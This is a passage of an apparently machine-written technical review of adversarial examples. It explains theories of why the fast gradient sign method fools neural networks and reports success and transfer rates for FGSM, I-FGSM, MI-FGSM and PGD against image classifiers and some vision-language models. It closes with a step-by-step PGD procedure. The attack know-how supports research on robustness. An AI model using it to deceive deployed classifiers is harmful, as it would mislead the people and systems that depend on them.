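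The same scaling provably holds at initialisation for a wide class of deep ReLU networks, both fully connected and convolutional. Each derivative of a class score is a sum over all the paths from an input value to that score. A larger network has more paths, but the standard initialisation shrinks the weights along them by exactly enough to compensate, so the result doesn't depend on the architecture. The ℓ1 norm of the input gradient grows as √d, and so does vulnerability under any ℓp norm with matched budgets. The proof doesn't cover residual networks, in which some connections skip layers.

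Because training changes the weights, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also tested the prediction on trained networks. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying neighbouring pixels, which adds inputs without adding information. They trained convolutional networks with the same number of parameters at each size and attacked them with PGD, using a budget of only 0.08% of the pixel range. Clean accuracy didn't depend on image size. The ℓ1 norm of the gradient grew in proportion to √d, as in the theorem, and vulnerability rose with the norm. √d is eight times larger for the largest images than for the smallest.

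Training on PGD examples weakened this dependence on image size, and strong enough training removed it, at about the point where accuracy on clean images began to fall. Ordinary training therefore tends to make gradients grow with image size, but this growth is avoidable. The gradients were also much larger on test images than on training images, and this gap grew as √d too. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that away from the training data, networks may fall back towards the gradients they had at initialisation.

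### A proof for random networks

Large gradients alone don't guarantee that one step will work, because the gradient could change along the way. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, proved that it changes very little in networks with random weights. They study

f(x) = (1/√k) Σ a_ℓ ψ(w_ℓ·x),

a network with k hidden neurons and one output, whose sign is the predicted class. Each w_ℓ is a random Gaussian vector of length about 1, each a_ℓ is +1 or −1 at random, and ψ is the activation function. The input x has length √d, so its coordinates are typically of size 1. The proof has four steps:

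1. The output has order 1, meaning that its typical size doesn't grow or shrink with d or k. Each neuron receives a standard normal input, and the random signs a_ℓ make the k terms partly cancel. Their sum has order √k, and the factor 1/√k brings it back to order 1.
2. The gradient also has length of order 1. For ReLU, the output and the length of the gradient both have a typical size of about √(1/2), or 0.71.
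3. The gradient stays nearly constant within any distance that is small compared with √d. For a smooth activation function, the matrix of second derivatives has a norm of about 1/√d, ignoring logarithms, so moving a distance r changes the gradient by only about r/√d.
4. A step of constant length against the gradient (or along it, if the output is negative) therefore changes the output by a constant amount. If the constant is large enough, the sign flips.

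A lemma links steps 3 and 4. Suppose the linear approximation predicts that a gradient step will change f by η. The actual change then differs from η by at most |η| times the largest relative change in the gradient within the length of the step. If the gradient changes by at most 10%, the actual change is at least 90% of the predicted one.

For a ReLU network whose d-dimensional input has length √d, moving the input a distance of about 1 is typically enough to change the sign of the output. The perturbation is therefore around 1/28 of the input's length at d = 784 and around 1/388 at d = 150,528.

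Step 3 needs a different argument for ReLU networks because ReLU has no useful second derivative. The gradient of a ReLU network changes only when neurons switch on or off, and Bubeck and colleagues show that a short move switches only a small fraction of them. Their ReLU theorem requires somewhat more neurons than inputs, but fewer than about exp(d^0.24). They add that a single direction, Σ a_ℓ w_ℓ, would work for every input, making it a universal perturbation for the network.

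In experiments with 10,000 random cases, a gradient step always flipped the sign when d and k were both above 50. The same happened in networks with up to six hidden layers, but at larger values of d and k.

*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extended the theorem to any fixed number of layers, as long as no layer is enormously wider than another. How much the gradient can change at a given layer depends largely on the narrowest layer up to that point. Some limit on depth is necessary, because if the number of layers grows as a power of d, a random ReLU network can compute a function so close to constant that it has no adversarial examples.

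The upper limit on width left open whether extremely wide networks are more robust. Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, removed that limit and allowed a much broader class of activation functions. They proved that the network is nearly linear only along the line that the attack follows, not in a whole region around x. This line depends on the random weights, which complicates the proof, but it depends on them only through a few projections. They fix those projections and treat the rest of the weights as fresh random numbers.

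### From random networks to trained ones

These theorems describe untrained networks, so a flipped sign isn't really an error. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks remain nearly linear. Montanari and Wu cite a proof that two-layer ReLU networks are vulnerable after training if they classify all their training data correctly, but it covers at most about √d training examples. For MNIST, that is 28 of the 60,000 training images. Bubeck and colleagues also note that networks trained on one-step adversarial examples can resist one-step attacks but still fail against multi-step attacks, which a theory of trained networks would have to account for.

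The theorems also concern plain gradient steps of bounded Euclidean length, not sign steps. For the networks of Bubeck and colleagues, the result seems easy to extend to sign steps, because their bound on the change in the gradient holds in every direction. The gradient of a random network is close to a Gaussian vector, and for such a vector the sign step achieves √(2/π), or about 80%, of the gain of a plain gradient step of equal length. A sign step about 1.25 times as long should therefore have the same effect. That corresponds to an ε of roughly 1.25/√d, or 0.003 at d = 150,528, for inputs whose coordinates are typically of size 1. This argument doesn't extend to Montanari and Wu's theorem, because it controls the network only along the gradient itself.

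### Boundary tilting

*A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) raises three objections to the linear explanation. The first is that although the perturbation's effect w·δ grows with the dimension d, the score w·x grows just as fast, so their ratio stays the same. Tanay and Griffin trained linear support vector machines to tell 3s from 7s, once on the usual 28 × 28 digits and once on digits enlarged to 200 × 200. To fool either model on 99% of the test digits, they had to change pixels by a root mean square of about 0.16, although the larger images had over 50 times as many pixels.

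This result is consistent with the √d law because the two rest on different assumptions about the weights. If the weights are random and unrelated to the image, the terms of w·x mostly cancel. The score then grows as √d times the typical weight, while the aligned change grows as d times that weight, so the ratio of change to score grows as √d. If the weights resemble a picture of the difference between the classes, as they did in these support vector machines, the terms of w·x add up too and the ratio stays constant. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found growth with d under ordinary training and none under strong robust training.

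Tanay and Griffin's second objection is that not every linear classifier has adversarial examples. In their toy problem, the left half of every image is random noise, and the right half is all black in one class and all white in the other. A linear support vector machine gives the noisy half weights near zero and the right half equal weights. To change its answer, an attacker has to turn the right half grey, which takes an ℓ∞ perturbation of about ε = 0.5. A person would also see the resulting image as between the two classes.

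This refutes the claim that linearity always produces adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues claimed only that a linear model *can* have them if its input has enough dimensions. A linear score s changes sign when ε‖w‖₁ exceeds |s|, so a linear model's vulnerability depends on how large the score is relative to the weights.

The third objection is that linear models on MNIST are a poor guide to how deep networks behave on photographs. The perturbations that fool the linear models are plainly visible and look like the average 3 minus the average 7, while those that fool deep networks are nearly invisible and look like noise.

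Tanay and Griffin propose that adversarial examples arise when the decision boundary lies close to the data. Natural images vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. Tilting the boundary along a direction of low variance can bring it closer to every image without misclassifying any more of them. For example, suppose the first of two features is +1 or −1 according to the class, and the second is noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. A classifier that uses the sign of x₁ has its boundary at a distance of 1 from each class. A second classifier that uses the sign of x₁ + 20x₂ makes fewer than one error in a million, but its boundary is only 0.05 away, so only the second is easy to attack, even though both are linear.

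In their experiments with support vector machines, strong regularisation (a penalty on large weights) kept the boundary nearly upright, while weak regularisation let it tilt. A follow-up, *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019), conjectures that training on adversarial examples removes the tilt in deep networks. The loss gradient is generally perpendicular to the boundary, so removing the tilt would make the gradient point towards other plausible images instead of away from the data.

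Boundary tilting is better read as refining the linear explanation than as replacing it. It gives a reason why some linear classifiers have large weights in directions that barely matter for accuracy, and the sign step exploits those weights.

### Linear enough for one step

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) tested the linearity assumption directly. A ReLU network is linear (apart from a constant) as long as no neuron switches on or off, so it divides the input space into regions with a different linear function in each. The paper's algorithm finds every point where a straight line between two inputs crosses into a new region.

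Sotoudeh and Thakur applied their method to lines from test images to their FGSM versions. Each line crossed many linear regions, typically more than a line in a random direction did. In one comparison on normally trained networks, the median ratio of FGSM to random crossings was 1.36, and the middle half of the ratios ran from 0.99 to 1.76. The networks were, if anything, less linear in the attack direction than in a random one, and Sotoudeh and Thakur concluded that they had falsified the assumption behind the linear explanation.

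The result rules out exact linearity, but FGSM doesn't require it. Goodfellow and colleagues had already described the class scores as piecewise linear. Crossing from one linear region to the next may change the slope very little, as in the random networks studied by Bubeck and colleagues.

Sotoudeh and Thakur recognised this and also measured how far the gradient changes along the way. They compared the gradient at the original image, which FGSM uses, with the gradient in each region on the line. The average error was above 250%, so the linear approximation was poor over these distances. This is stronger evidence against the linear explanation than the count of regions, but it still doesn't measure what determines whether the attack works. The rise in loss is exactly

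J(x + δ) − J(x) = ∫₀¹ ∇J(x + tδ)·δ dt,

which is the average slope along the path. Components of the gradient at right angles to δ contribute nothing to it. If the gradient gained such a component 2.5 times as long as itself, the gradient error would be 250% and the loss would rise exactly as before. For the attack to succeed, the slope along this one line only has to stay high enough on average to carry the image across the boundary.

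Other evidence suggests that first-order effects account for much of the vulnerability of trained networks, at least for small budgets. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with several kinds of gradient penalty and adversarial training, then attacked them with PGD at a budget of 0.5% of the pixel range. Vulnerability depended almost entirely on the average size of the gradient, regardless of the training method. But that budget is only about 1.3/255. At 8/255, a linear approximation has to hold over a distance six times as long. The approximation can also fail if training makes the loss curve near the images.

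The same change in input crossed up to five times fewer linear regions in networks trained with PGD, or with DiffAI, a method that trains against mathematical bounds on the worst case. These networks were more robust yet closer to linear, which suggests that linearity by itself does not cause vulnerability. A network can be close to linear and still robust if its slope is small.

### Predictive but fragile features

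The linear explanation doesn't account for why a network puts so much weight on patterns that people can't see. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas et al., 2019) proposes that these patterns help the network predict the correct label. *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (Barati, Safabakhsh and Rahmati, 2021) summarises the idea by calling a feature predictive if it correlates with the correct label on ordinary data, and non-robust if a small adversarial perturbation can spoil that correlation. Training rewards accuracy alone, so a network uses both robust and non-robust features. When Ilyas and colleagues removed the non-robust features from the training images, the resulting networks were less vulnerable but also less accurate.

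"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" reports a surprising experiment. It perturbed each training image towards a wrong class and labelled the image with that class, so to a person the whole training set looked mislabelled. A new network trained on these images still classified clean images correctly. It must have learned something about real images from the perturbations, so they weren't just meaningless noise that exploited a flaw in one network.

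Montanari and Wu point out that this view is compatible with approximate linearity. Fragile features would explain which directions have large weights, and linearity would explain how one step can exploit so many of them at once. The two accounts differ more in what they imply for defences. If fragile features are useful, stopping a network from using them should reduce its accuracy, whatever its architecture.

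### Features that share directions

Research in 2025 and 2026 has added an explanation based on how networks store information. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, survey the theory of superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A layer's activation is then a sum of feature directions v_i, each multiplied by the strength a_i of that feature. Since there are too many directions for all of them to be at right angles, reading feature j gives

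v_j·h = a_j + Σ_{i≠j} a_i (v_j·v_i).

The second term is interference from the other features. On ordinary inputs most features are absent, so the interference is small and a nonlinear unit such as a ReLU can suppress it. But an attacker can activate many features slightly, choosing each sign so that the interference adds up, just as small pixel changes add up in the linear explanation.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested the idea in a small linear network that identifies which of k classes has the most evidence in its input. The network first compresses the input into m dimensions. When m was smaller than k, the class directions overlapped, and PGD found perturbations with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97 to those predicted from the overlaps. When m equaled k, 1,000 attempts at each perturbation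 budget produced no adversarial examples, because any change large enough to alter the network's answer also altered the correct answer.

Both networks are linear, so the experiment supports Tanay and Griffin's point that linearity isn't sufficient. Stevinson and colleagues say their account refines the linear explanation, with linearity making gradient attacks possible and the overlaps determining which directions are sensitive. They also argue that the same feature can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on whether its direction overlaps with those that decide the class, so they disagree with the idea that a feature is fragile in itself.

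The overlaps also affected whether attacks transferred between networks. Only 5% of attacks transferred when the training data did not determine the arrangement of the class directions, because networks trained from different random starts arranged them differently. The rate was 98% when strong correlations in the data led every network to nearly the same arrangement.

The evidence is weaker for realistic classifiers. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, a common type of image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer before the output. When that layer had two dimensions for the ten classes, the overlaps predicted how an attack would shift the scores of the other classes, with a correlation of 0.89, but the networks were only 58.7% accurate. With ten dimensions, accuracy rose to 89.3% and the correlation fell to 0.16. Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is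 sufficient for vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) go further and suggest that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. They trained small networks to store 100 features in 20 dimensions, then attacked them by adding a little random noise and taking a single gradient step. Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, although vulnerability dipped where features paired up in opposite directions. Training on adversarial examples reduced superposition, which suggests that superposition and vulnerability influence each other.

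No one can yet set the amount of superposition in a full-sized network, so Gorton and Lewis measured it indirectly. They trained sparse autoencoders, which approximate a layer's activations as a combination of a few features, on several versions of ResNet18, an ImageNet classifier. The autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust versions more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. However, Shi and colleagues found that on several common tests, autoencoders whose feature directions barely move from their random starting values score nearly as well as fully trained ones, which is a reason for caution about such tools.

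Gorton and Lewis also compared FGSM with PGD. If attacks work through interference, adversarial images should activate more features than clean ones. At the first layer, FGSM raised the average number of active features from 36 to 46, more than PGD did. At the last stage, FGSM raised it only from 126 to 128, while PGD raised it to 351. They suggest that taking many steps better exploits interference that builds up through the layers. Superposition may therefore explain PGD's success better than FGSM's. The evidence that it explains FGSM's success still comes mainly from small models.

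## How well the attack works on image classifiers

An attacker with access to the weights can use FGSM to fool small classifiers on most inputs and large ImageNet networks on roughly half to three quarters of them. FGSM can also fool models whose weights the attacker has never seen, but the success rate varies from about one in ten to more than half, depending on the model used to generate the adversarial images and the model being attacked.

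### The first measurements

Goodfellow and colleagues started with a logistic regression model that tells 3s from 7s in MNIST. It misclassified 1.6% of clean digits and 99% of digits altered by an FGSM step with ε = 0.25. In this model the signs of the gradient depend only on the weights and the label, so the attack adds one fixed pattern to every 3 and the opposite pattern to every 7. To a person, the pattern does not look related to 3s and 7s.

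They then attacked three models that recognise all ten digits, and a convolutional network on CIFAR-10.

| Model | Data | ε | Error under FGSM | Average confidence in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax classifier | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| RBF network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

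A change of 0.25 is about 64 of the 255 steps in an 8-bit image, which is easy to see. People can still read the digits because nearly all MNIST pixels are either ink, with values close to 1, or blank, with values close to 0. After the attack, a blank pixel is at most about 0.25 and an inked one at least about 0.75, so a gap of about 0.5 remains. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that a classifier should cope with this as easily as a person does. Rounding every pixel to 0 or 1 would undo the attack wherever the original pixel was exactly 0 or 1. Photographs lack this gap because their intermediate values carry shading and texture, so the size of change that is harmless on MNIST is a poor guide to what is harmless on other images.

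Goodfellow and colleagues preprocessed the CIFAR-10 images so that the values had a standard deviation of roughly 0.5. Their budget of 0.1 therefore moved each value by about a fifth of a standard deviation, not by 10% of the pixel range, so it can't be compared directly with a budget such as 8/255.

The best-known FGSM example is a photograph of a panda. GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered version "gibbon" with 99.3%. The budget was 0.007, which on GoogLeNet's input scale is the size of the smallest bit in an 8-bit image, so people can't see the difference. This is a single example, and Goodfellow and colleagues gave no error rate for GoogLeNet.

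### Fifty thousand photographs

In *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Kurakin and colleagues measured how much the attack reduces the accuracy of Inception v3, an ImageNet network. They attacked all 50,000 validation images at perturbation budgets from 2/255 to 128/255. The smallest budget halved top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which the network's first guess is right. It cut top-5 accuracy, which counts the first five guesses, by about 40%. Larger budgets did little more damage up to 32/255. Accuracy fell almost to zero at 128/255, but people couldn't recognise those pictures either. The team kept its later experiments to 16/255 or less, where the change looks like faint noise if it is visible at all.

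*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* reports a top-1 error of about 63% to 69% for Inception v3 under FGSM, with budgets from 2/255 to 32/255. The model gets about 22% of clean images wrong, so the attack adds 40 to 50 percentage points. The error rate varied by only six points across these budgets, whereas on a linear model, a budget sixteen times as large changes the score sixteen times as much.

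The one-step attack towards the least likely class was slightly stronger but levelled off in the same way. It reduced accuracy to 30.8% at 2/255, 27.2% at both 4/255 and 8/255, and 29.5% at 16/255. Taking many small steps towards that class made the network misclassify more than 99% of images.

### Networks in 2025 and 2026

Undefended classifiers remain easy to fool. *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction* (Evans, Jandu and colleagues, 2026) mainly covers attacks on compressed images but also includes attacks on uncompressed ones. Its CIFAR-10 results cover two convolutional networks (ResNets) and a large vision transformer (ViT-L/16). Both FGSM and PGD used a perturbation budget of 0.06, or about 15/255.

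| Model | Clean accuracy | Under FGSM | Under PGD | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 94.98% | 18.72% | 0.00% | 1.32% |
| ResNet-50 | 94.65% | 15.78% | 0.00% | 1.56% |
| ViT-L/16 | 98.12% | 22.67% | 12.05% | 8.74% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy, so FGSM leaves these models only somewhat better than chance, while PGD makes the ResNets misclassify every image. The AutoAttack column is harder to interpret because Evans and colleagues don't state the attack's budget, and its images were less distorted on average. AutoAttack still lowered the transformer's accuracy more than PGD did, so the model's 12.05% accuracy under PGD overstates its robustness.

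*Empirical evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe methods for constructing white-box adversarial attacks* (2025) reports FGSM results for another vision transformer on CIFAR-10. Accuracy fell from 97.28% on clean images to 22.58% at a budget of 8/255, 15.98% at 16/255, 13.24% at 32/255 and 12.67% at 64/255. As with Inception v3, most of the drop in accuracy came at the smallest budget tested.

On ImageNet, FGSM reduces accuracy less than multi-step attacks do. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) attacked ResNet-50 at 16/255. FGSM fooled it on 49.2% of images, and ten smaller sign steps fooled it on 99.6%. In the ImageNet tests by Evans and colleagues, ViT-L/16's accuracy fell from 78.83% to 48.21% under FGSM, 6.30% under PGD and 6.87% under AutoAttack. The budgets in those tests weren't equal, and the reported distortion was much larger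 for FGSM than for PGD. This makes FGSM's weaker result more striking but its exact figure less useful.

*Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) compared FGSM with seven-step PGD while fine-tuning transformers on adversarial examples. The two attacks produced similar perturbations at small budgets, but FGSM became weaker relative to PGD as the budget grew.

Recent evidence on vision-language models comes from PGD rather than FGSM. CLIP, a vision-language model that matches images to written descriptions, can classify pictures from datasets it wasn't trained on. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Zero-Shot CLIP with Confidence-Aware Weighting* (2025) measured an average accuracy of 3.65% for undefended CLIP over 15 datasets, using 100 steps of PGD at budgets of 1/255 to 4/255. FGSM would normally leave accuracy higher, but these results don't show by how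 much.

Robustness is harder to assess in models that write answers. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) tested PGD on the open model LLaVA-1.5-13B, using 500 questions about pictures. Accuracy was 87.4% without the attack and 36 percentage points lower at a budget of 255/255. That budget lets the attacker replace the picture with any other, so the remaining accuracy is weak evidence of robustness. The model may be able to answer some questions from the wording alone, and the attack may have been much weaker than the strongest possible one.

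The loss can also be a poor guide to what such a model will write. *Corrupted but Correct* (2026) used PGD to try to make Qwen2.5-VL-7B, another open model, produce a three-token caption. The attack brought the loss on that caption close to zero, measured by feeding the model the correct preceding words, but the text the model generated on its own didn't change. FGSM also optimises only the loss, so it could have the same problem.

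### Computing the step on another model

To transfer FGSM, an attacker computes the step on a substitute model and applies it to the target's input, without querying the target beforehand. The attack's success depends on how often the signs of the two models' input gradients agree.

Write g for the target's gradient, and let q be the share of its total absolute size ‖g‖₁ that lies in coordinates where the substitute's gradient has the same sign. Each of those coordinates raises the target's loss to first order, and each of the others lowers it. The predicted rise is therefore

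ε‖g‖₁(2q − 1).

The transferred step has the full white-box effect when q = 1, 20% of it when q = 0.6, and no effect when q = 0.5. For a CIFAR-10 picture and a gradient with Gaussian entries, even 20% is about nine times the effect of a typical random pattern.

Kurakin and colleagues demonstrated such an attack on a phone app. They altered a photograph of a washing machine, printed the clean and altered versions, and pointed the phone's camera at the prints. The app recognised the clean print as a washer and misclassified the altered ones.

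### Shared mistakes and ensembles

Goodfellow and colleagues found that when the softmax classifier and the maxout network both got a digit wrong, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. For the RBF network and the maxout network, the rate was 54.3%. Of all the digits that fooled the maxout network, the softmax classifier chose the same wrong class for 54.6% and the RBF network for 16.0%.

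The softmax classifier misclassified about 65% of the digits that the maxout network got wrong, and the RBF network misclassified about 29% (dividing the second pair of figures by the first gives these percentages). Most of the attacks therefore did not transfer to the RBF network. When it was wrong, it chose the same wrong digit as the maxout network far more often than the 11% expected from a random choice among the nine wrong digits.

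Averaging several networks offers little protection, because different networks share so many mistakes. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked an ensemble of twelve maxout networks. The ensemble's error rate was 91.1% when they computed the gradient through all twelve networks, and still 87.9% when they computed it through only one.

### One step or many

An attack that does more damage to the substitute doesn't necessarily do more damage to the target. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin and colleagues compared three attacks on four ImageNet networks with a perturbation size of 16/255. Two were copies of Inception v3 with different random starts, one was an Inception v3 with a different activation function, and one was the newer Inception v4. The attacks were FGSM; the basic iterative method (I-FGSM), which repeats small FGSM steps and clips the result to the norm ball; and an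 iterative attack towards the least likely class.

The transfer rate here is the share of altered images that the target model misclassifies, counting only images that the source model classified correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it. The target's error rate on all the altered images was also reported.

| Attack | Error on the source model | Transfer rate | Error on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
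| FGSM | 62–70% | 47–59% | 45–55% |
| I-FGSM | 73–79% | 30–46% | 40–51% |
| Iterative, least likely class | 99–100% | 9–15% | 27–35% |

Kurakin and colleagues concluded that one-step attacks are best for black-box use. They suggested that iterative attacks overfit to the parameters of one network, but did not test this further.

The transfer rate overstates FGSM's advantage over I-FGSM. Averaged over the twelve pairs of different networks, FGSM leads by about 15 percentage points in transfer rate but only by about 5 in error on the target. One likely reason is that FGSM fools the source on fewer images, and these are probably the ones that any model is more likely to get wrong. The target's error rate also includes images that it would misclassify without an attack, but it is still the more useful figure for an attacker who wants to cause as many errors as possible.

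The least-likely-class attack barely raised the target model's error rate above the roughly 22% it had on clean images. But the attack tries to make the model choose one specific, unlikely class, which is harder than causing any error, so the result isn't a fair comparison of multi-step and one-step attacks.

### Adding momentum

An iterative attack with momentum can be strong on the source model and still transfer well. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, introduced the momentum iterative fast gradient sign method (MI-FGSM). It keeps a running sum m of past gradients and takes the sign of that sum:

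m_{t+1} = μ·m_t + ∇ₓJ(x_t, y) / ‖∇ₓJ(x_t, y)‖₁

x_{t+1} = x_t + α·sign(m_{t+1}).

The sum starts at m₀ = 0. Each of the T steps has size α = ε/T, so the total change can't exceed ε. Dividing each gradient by its ℓ1 norm stops an unusually large one from dominating the sum. The decay factor μ controls how much earlier gradients count. With μ = 0 the attack is I-FGSM, and with μ = 1 it weights all the normalised gradients equally. The attack transferred best at around μ = 1.

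Dong and colleagues tested four ordinary ImageNet networks on 1,000 images, with a budget of 16/255 and ten steps for the iterative attacks. From Inception v3, the success rates were:

| Attack | Inception v3 (source) | Inception v4 | Inception-ResNet v2 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.3% | 28.2% | 26.2% | 25.3% |
| I-FGSM | 100.0% | 22.8% | 19.9% | 16.2% |
| MI-FGSM | 100.0% | 48.8% | 48.0% | 35.6% |

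FGSM transferred better than I-FGSM in ten of the twelve pairs of source and target, and MI-FGSM transferred best in all twelve.

They attribute this to FGSM underfitting the source model, because the loss isn't linear over such a distance, and to I-FGSM overfitting it by climbing into a local maximum that other models don't share. In support, they found that I-FGSM's success rate against other models gradually fell as the number of steps rose from one to ten, while MI-FGSM's stayed high. Momentum also made the direction of the perturbation change less from step to step.

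Another possible reason, which Dong and colleagues mention, is that steadier directions make the perturbation longer in ℓ2. If a coordinate's sign flips between steps, some of its movement cancels and it ends up short of ±ε. FGSM moves every coordinate by the full ε, apart from clipping and zero derivatives. In CIFAR-10 measurements by Evans and colleagues on ResNet-18, the mean squared change from FGSM was about 2.8 times that from PGD at the same ℓ∞ budget. Part of FGSM's early advantage in transfer may therefore have come from larger perturbations. However, FGSM's perturbation is already about as long in ℓ2 as the ℓ∞ ball allows, so size can't explain the success of MI-FGSM, whose direction must also be better.

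Attacking several substitutes at once reverses the early finding even without momentum. Dong and colleagues averaged three networks' class scores before the softmax, attacked the average, and tested the result on the fourth network. FGSM fooled the fourth network on 35.9% to 45.7% of images, I-FGSM on 43.5% to 72.1%, and MI-FGSM on 69.6% to 87.9%. This fits the overfitting explanation, because a perturbation that has to fool three networks can't rely on the quirks of one. Dong and colleagues compare attacking several networks to training a model on more data. Their momentum attacks on ensembles won both the untargeted and targeted attack tracks of a 2017 competition at the machine learning conference NIPS.

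### Transfer to newer architectures

Wang and colleagues tested more than a hundred transfer attacks under common settings, with 1,000 images, a budget of 16/255 and ten steps for most untargeted attacks. The success rates below are for perturbations computed on ResNet-50. VGG-16 and Inception v3 are older convolutional networks, while ViT and Swin are transformers.

| Attack | ResNet-50 (source) | VGG-16 | Inception v3 | ViT | Swin |
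|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2% | 54.6% | 32.8% | 11.9% | 19.4% |
| I-FGSM | 99.6% | 36.5% | 17.7% | 7.5% | 15.7% |
| MI-FGSM | 99.9% | 57.9% | 37.4% | 14.5% | 28.1% |
| VMI-FGSM | 99.6% | 70.8% | 57.3% | 31.9% | 53.5% |
| MEF | 99.3% | 95.3% | 91.4% | 68.4% | 88.3% |
| OPS | 99.8% | 98.8% | 98.7% | 90.6% | 96.3% |

The early ranking still holds, with FGSM transferring better than I-FGSM to every ordinary network in the benchmark and MI-FGSM transferring better than both. FGSM fooled VGG-16 more often than it fooled the network it was computed on. Momentum alone adds only 3.3 percentage points over FGSM on VGG-16 and 2.6 on ViT.

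The larger gains come from using more than one gradient per step. VMI-FGSM corrects each gradient using the average gradient over nearby images. MEF searches for a region where the loss is also high for neighbouring images, since such a region should be less specific to one model. OPS combines gradients computed under many image transformations and random perturbations. All three methods need far more computation than FGSM, which uses a single gradient.

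Plain sign attacks transfer poorly from convolutional networks to transformers. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) found the same pattern with MI-FGSM. Attacks computed on ResNet-34 fooled other convolutional networks on 36.8% to 47.2% of images and four transformer-based networks on 12.3% to 25.9%. Other attacks made on convolutional networks can still fool transformers. OPS fooled ViT on 90.6% of images, compared with 11.9% for FGSM from the same source.

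Wang and colleagues also warn that many published improvements disappear in a fair comparison. Several gradient-based attacks newer than VMI-FGSM transfer less well than it does, which the team attributes to papers that compared new methods with weak baselines.

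## Where one step fails and many steps succeed

FGSM uses the gradient at the original input to predict the loss at the edge of the norm ball. If the loss curves sharply in between, the step can end where the loss is lower than at the start. An attack that takes small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one can adjust its direction along the way.

### Overshooting the maximum

Take an input with a single coordinate, and suppose that changing it by δ changes the loss by

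L(δ) = δ − 5δ².

The derivative is 1 − 10δ. At the original input it equals 1, so FGSM raises the coordinate by the whole budget. With ε = 0.3, the linear approximation predicts that the loss will rise by 0.3, but it falls by 0.15 because the step goes far past the loss's peak at δ = 0.1.

Steps of 0.02 climb to the peak and stop there, because the derivative is then zero:

| Steps taken | δ | Change in loss | Derivative at δ |
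|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.018 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.032 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.042 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.048 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.050 | 0 |

A larger budget makes FGSM worse here. With ε = 0.1 it reaches the peak, with ε = 0.2 it leaves the loss unchanged, and with any larger ε it lowers the loss. For any loss of the form gδ − cδ²/2, with g and c positive, FGSM overshoots the peak once ε exceeds g/c and lowers the loss once ε exceeds 2g/c.

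With one coordinate, the attacker could fix this by trying shorter steps in the same direction. With thousands of coordinates, that may not be enough, because the best perturbation can differ from the FGSM one in its signs as well as its size. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) found adversarial perturbations with a negative inner product with the gradient at the original image. Under the linear approximation, these would lower the loss, so an FGSM step of any length would miss them.

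### Iterative attacks

The basic iterative method (I-FGSM) starts at x₀ = x and repeats a small FGSM step:

x_{t+1} = Clip_{x,ε}(x_t + α·sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x_t, y))).

The clipping keeps every coordinate within ε of its original value. Kurakin and colleagues set the step size α to 1/255. They set the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, with ε in units of 1/255, which gives 10 steps at ε = 8/255 and 20 at ε = 16/255.

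PGD is nearly the same attack with a random starting point. Under ℓ∞ it works as follows:

1. Start: add a random number between −ε and ε to each coordinate of x.
2. Gradient: compute the input gradient at the current point.
3. Step: move each coordinate by α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
4. Projection: return any coordinate that has left the norm ball or the valid pixel range to the nearest allowed value.
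5. Repeat the gradient, step and projection a fixed number of times.
6. Restart from new random points, and count the attack as successful if any run fools the model.

If the steps are too large, the attack can keep overshooting the peak. In the one-dimensional example, steps of 0.03 end up alternating between 0.09 and 0.12 without reaching it. If the steps are too small, the attack may not cross the ball in the number of steps allowed. For CIFAR-10 with a ball of radius 8/255, Mądry and colleagues used steps of 2/255, with 7 steps in training and 20 in their hardest test. Seven such steps can move a value by 14/255, almost the full width of the ball.

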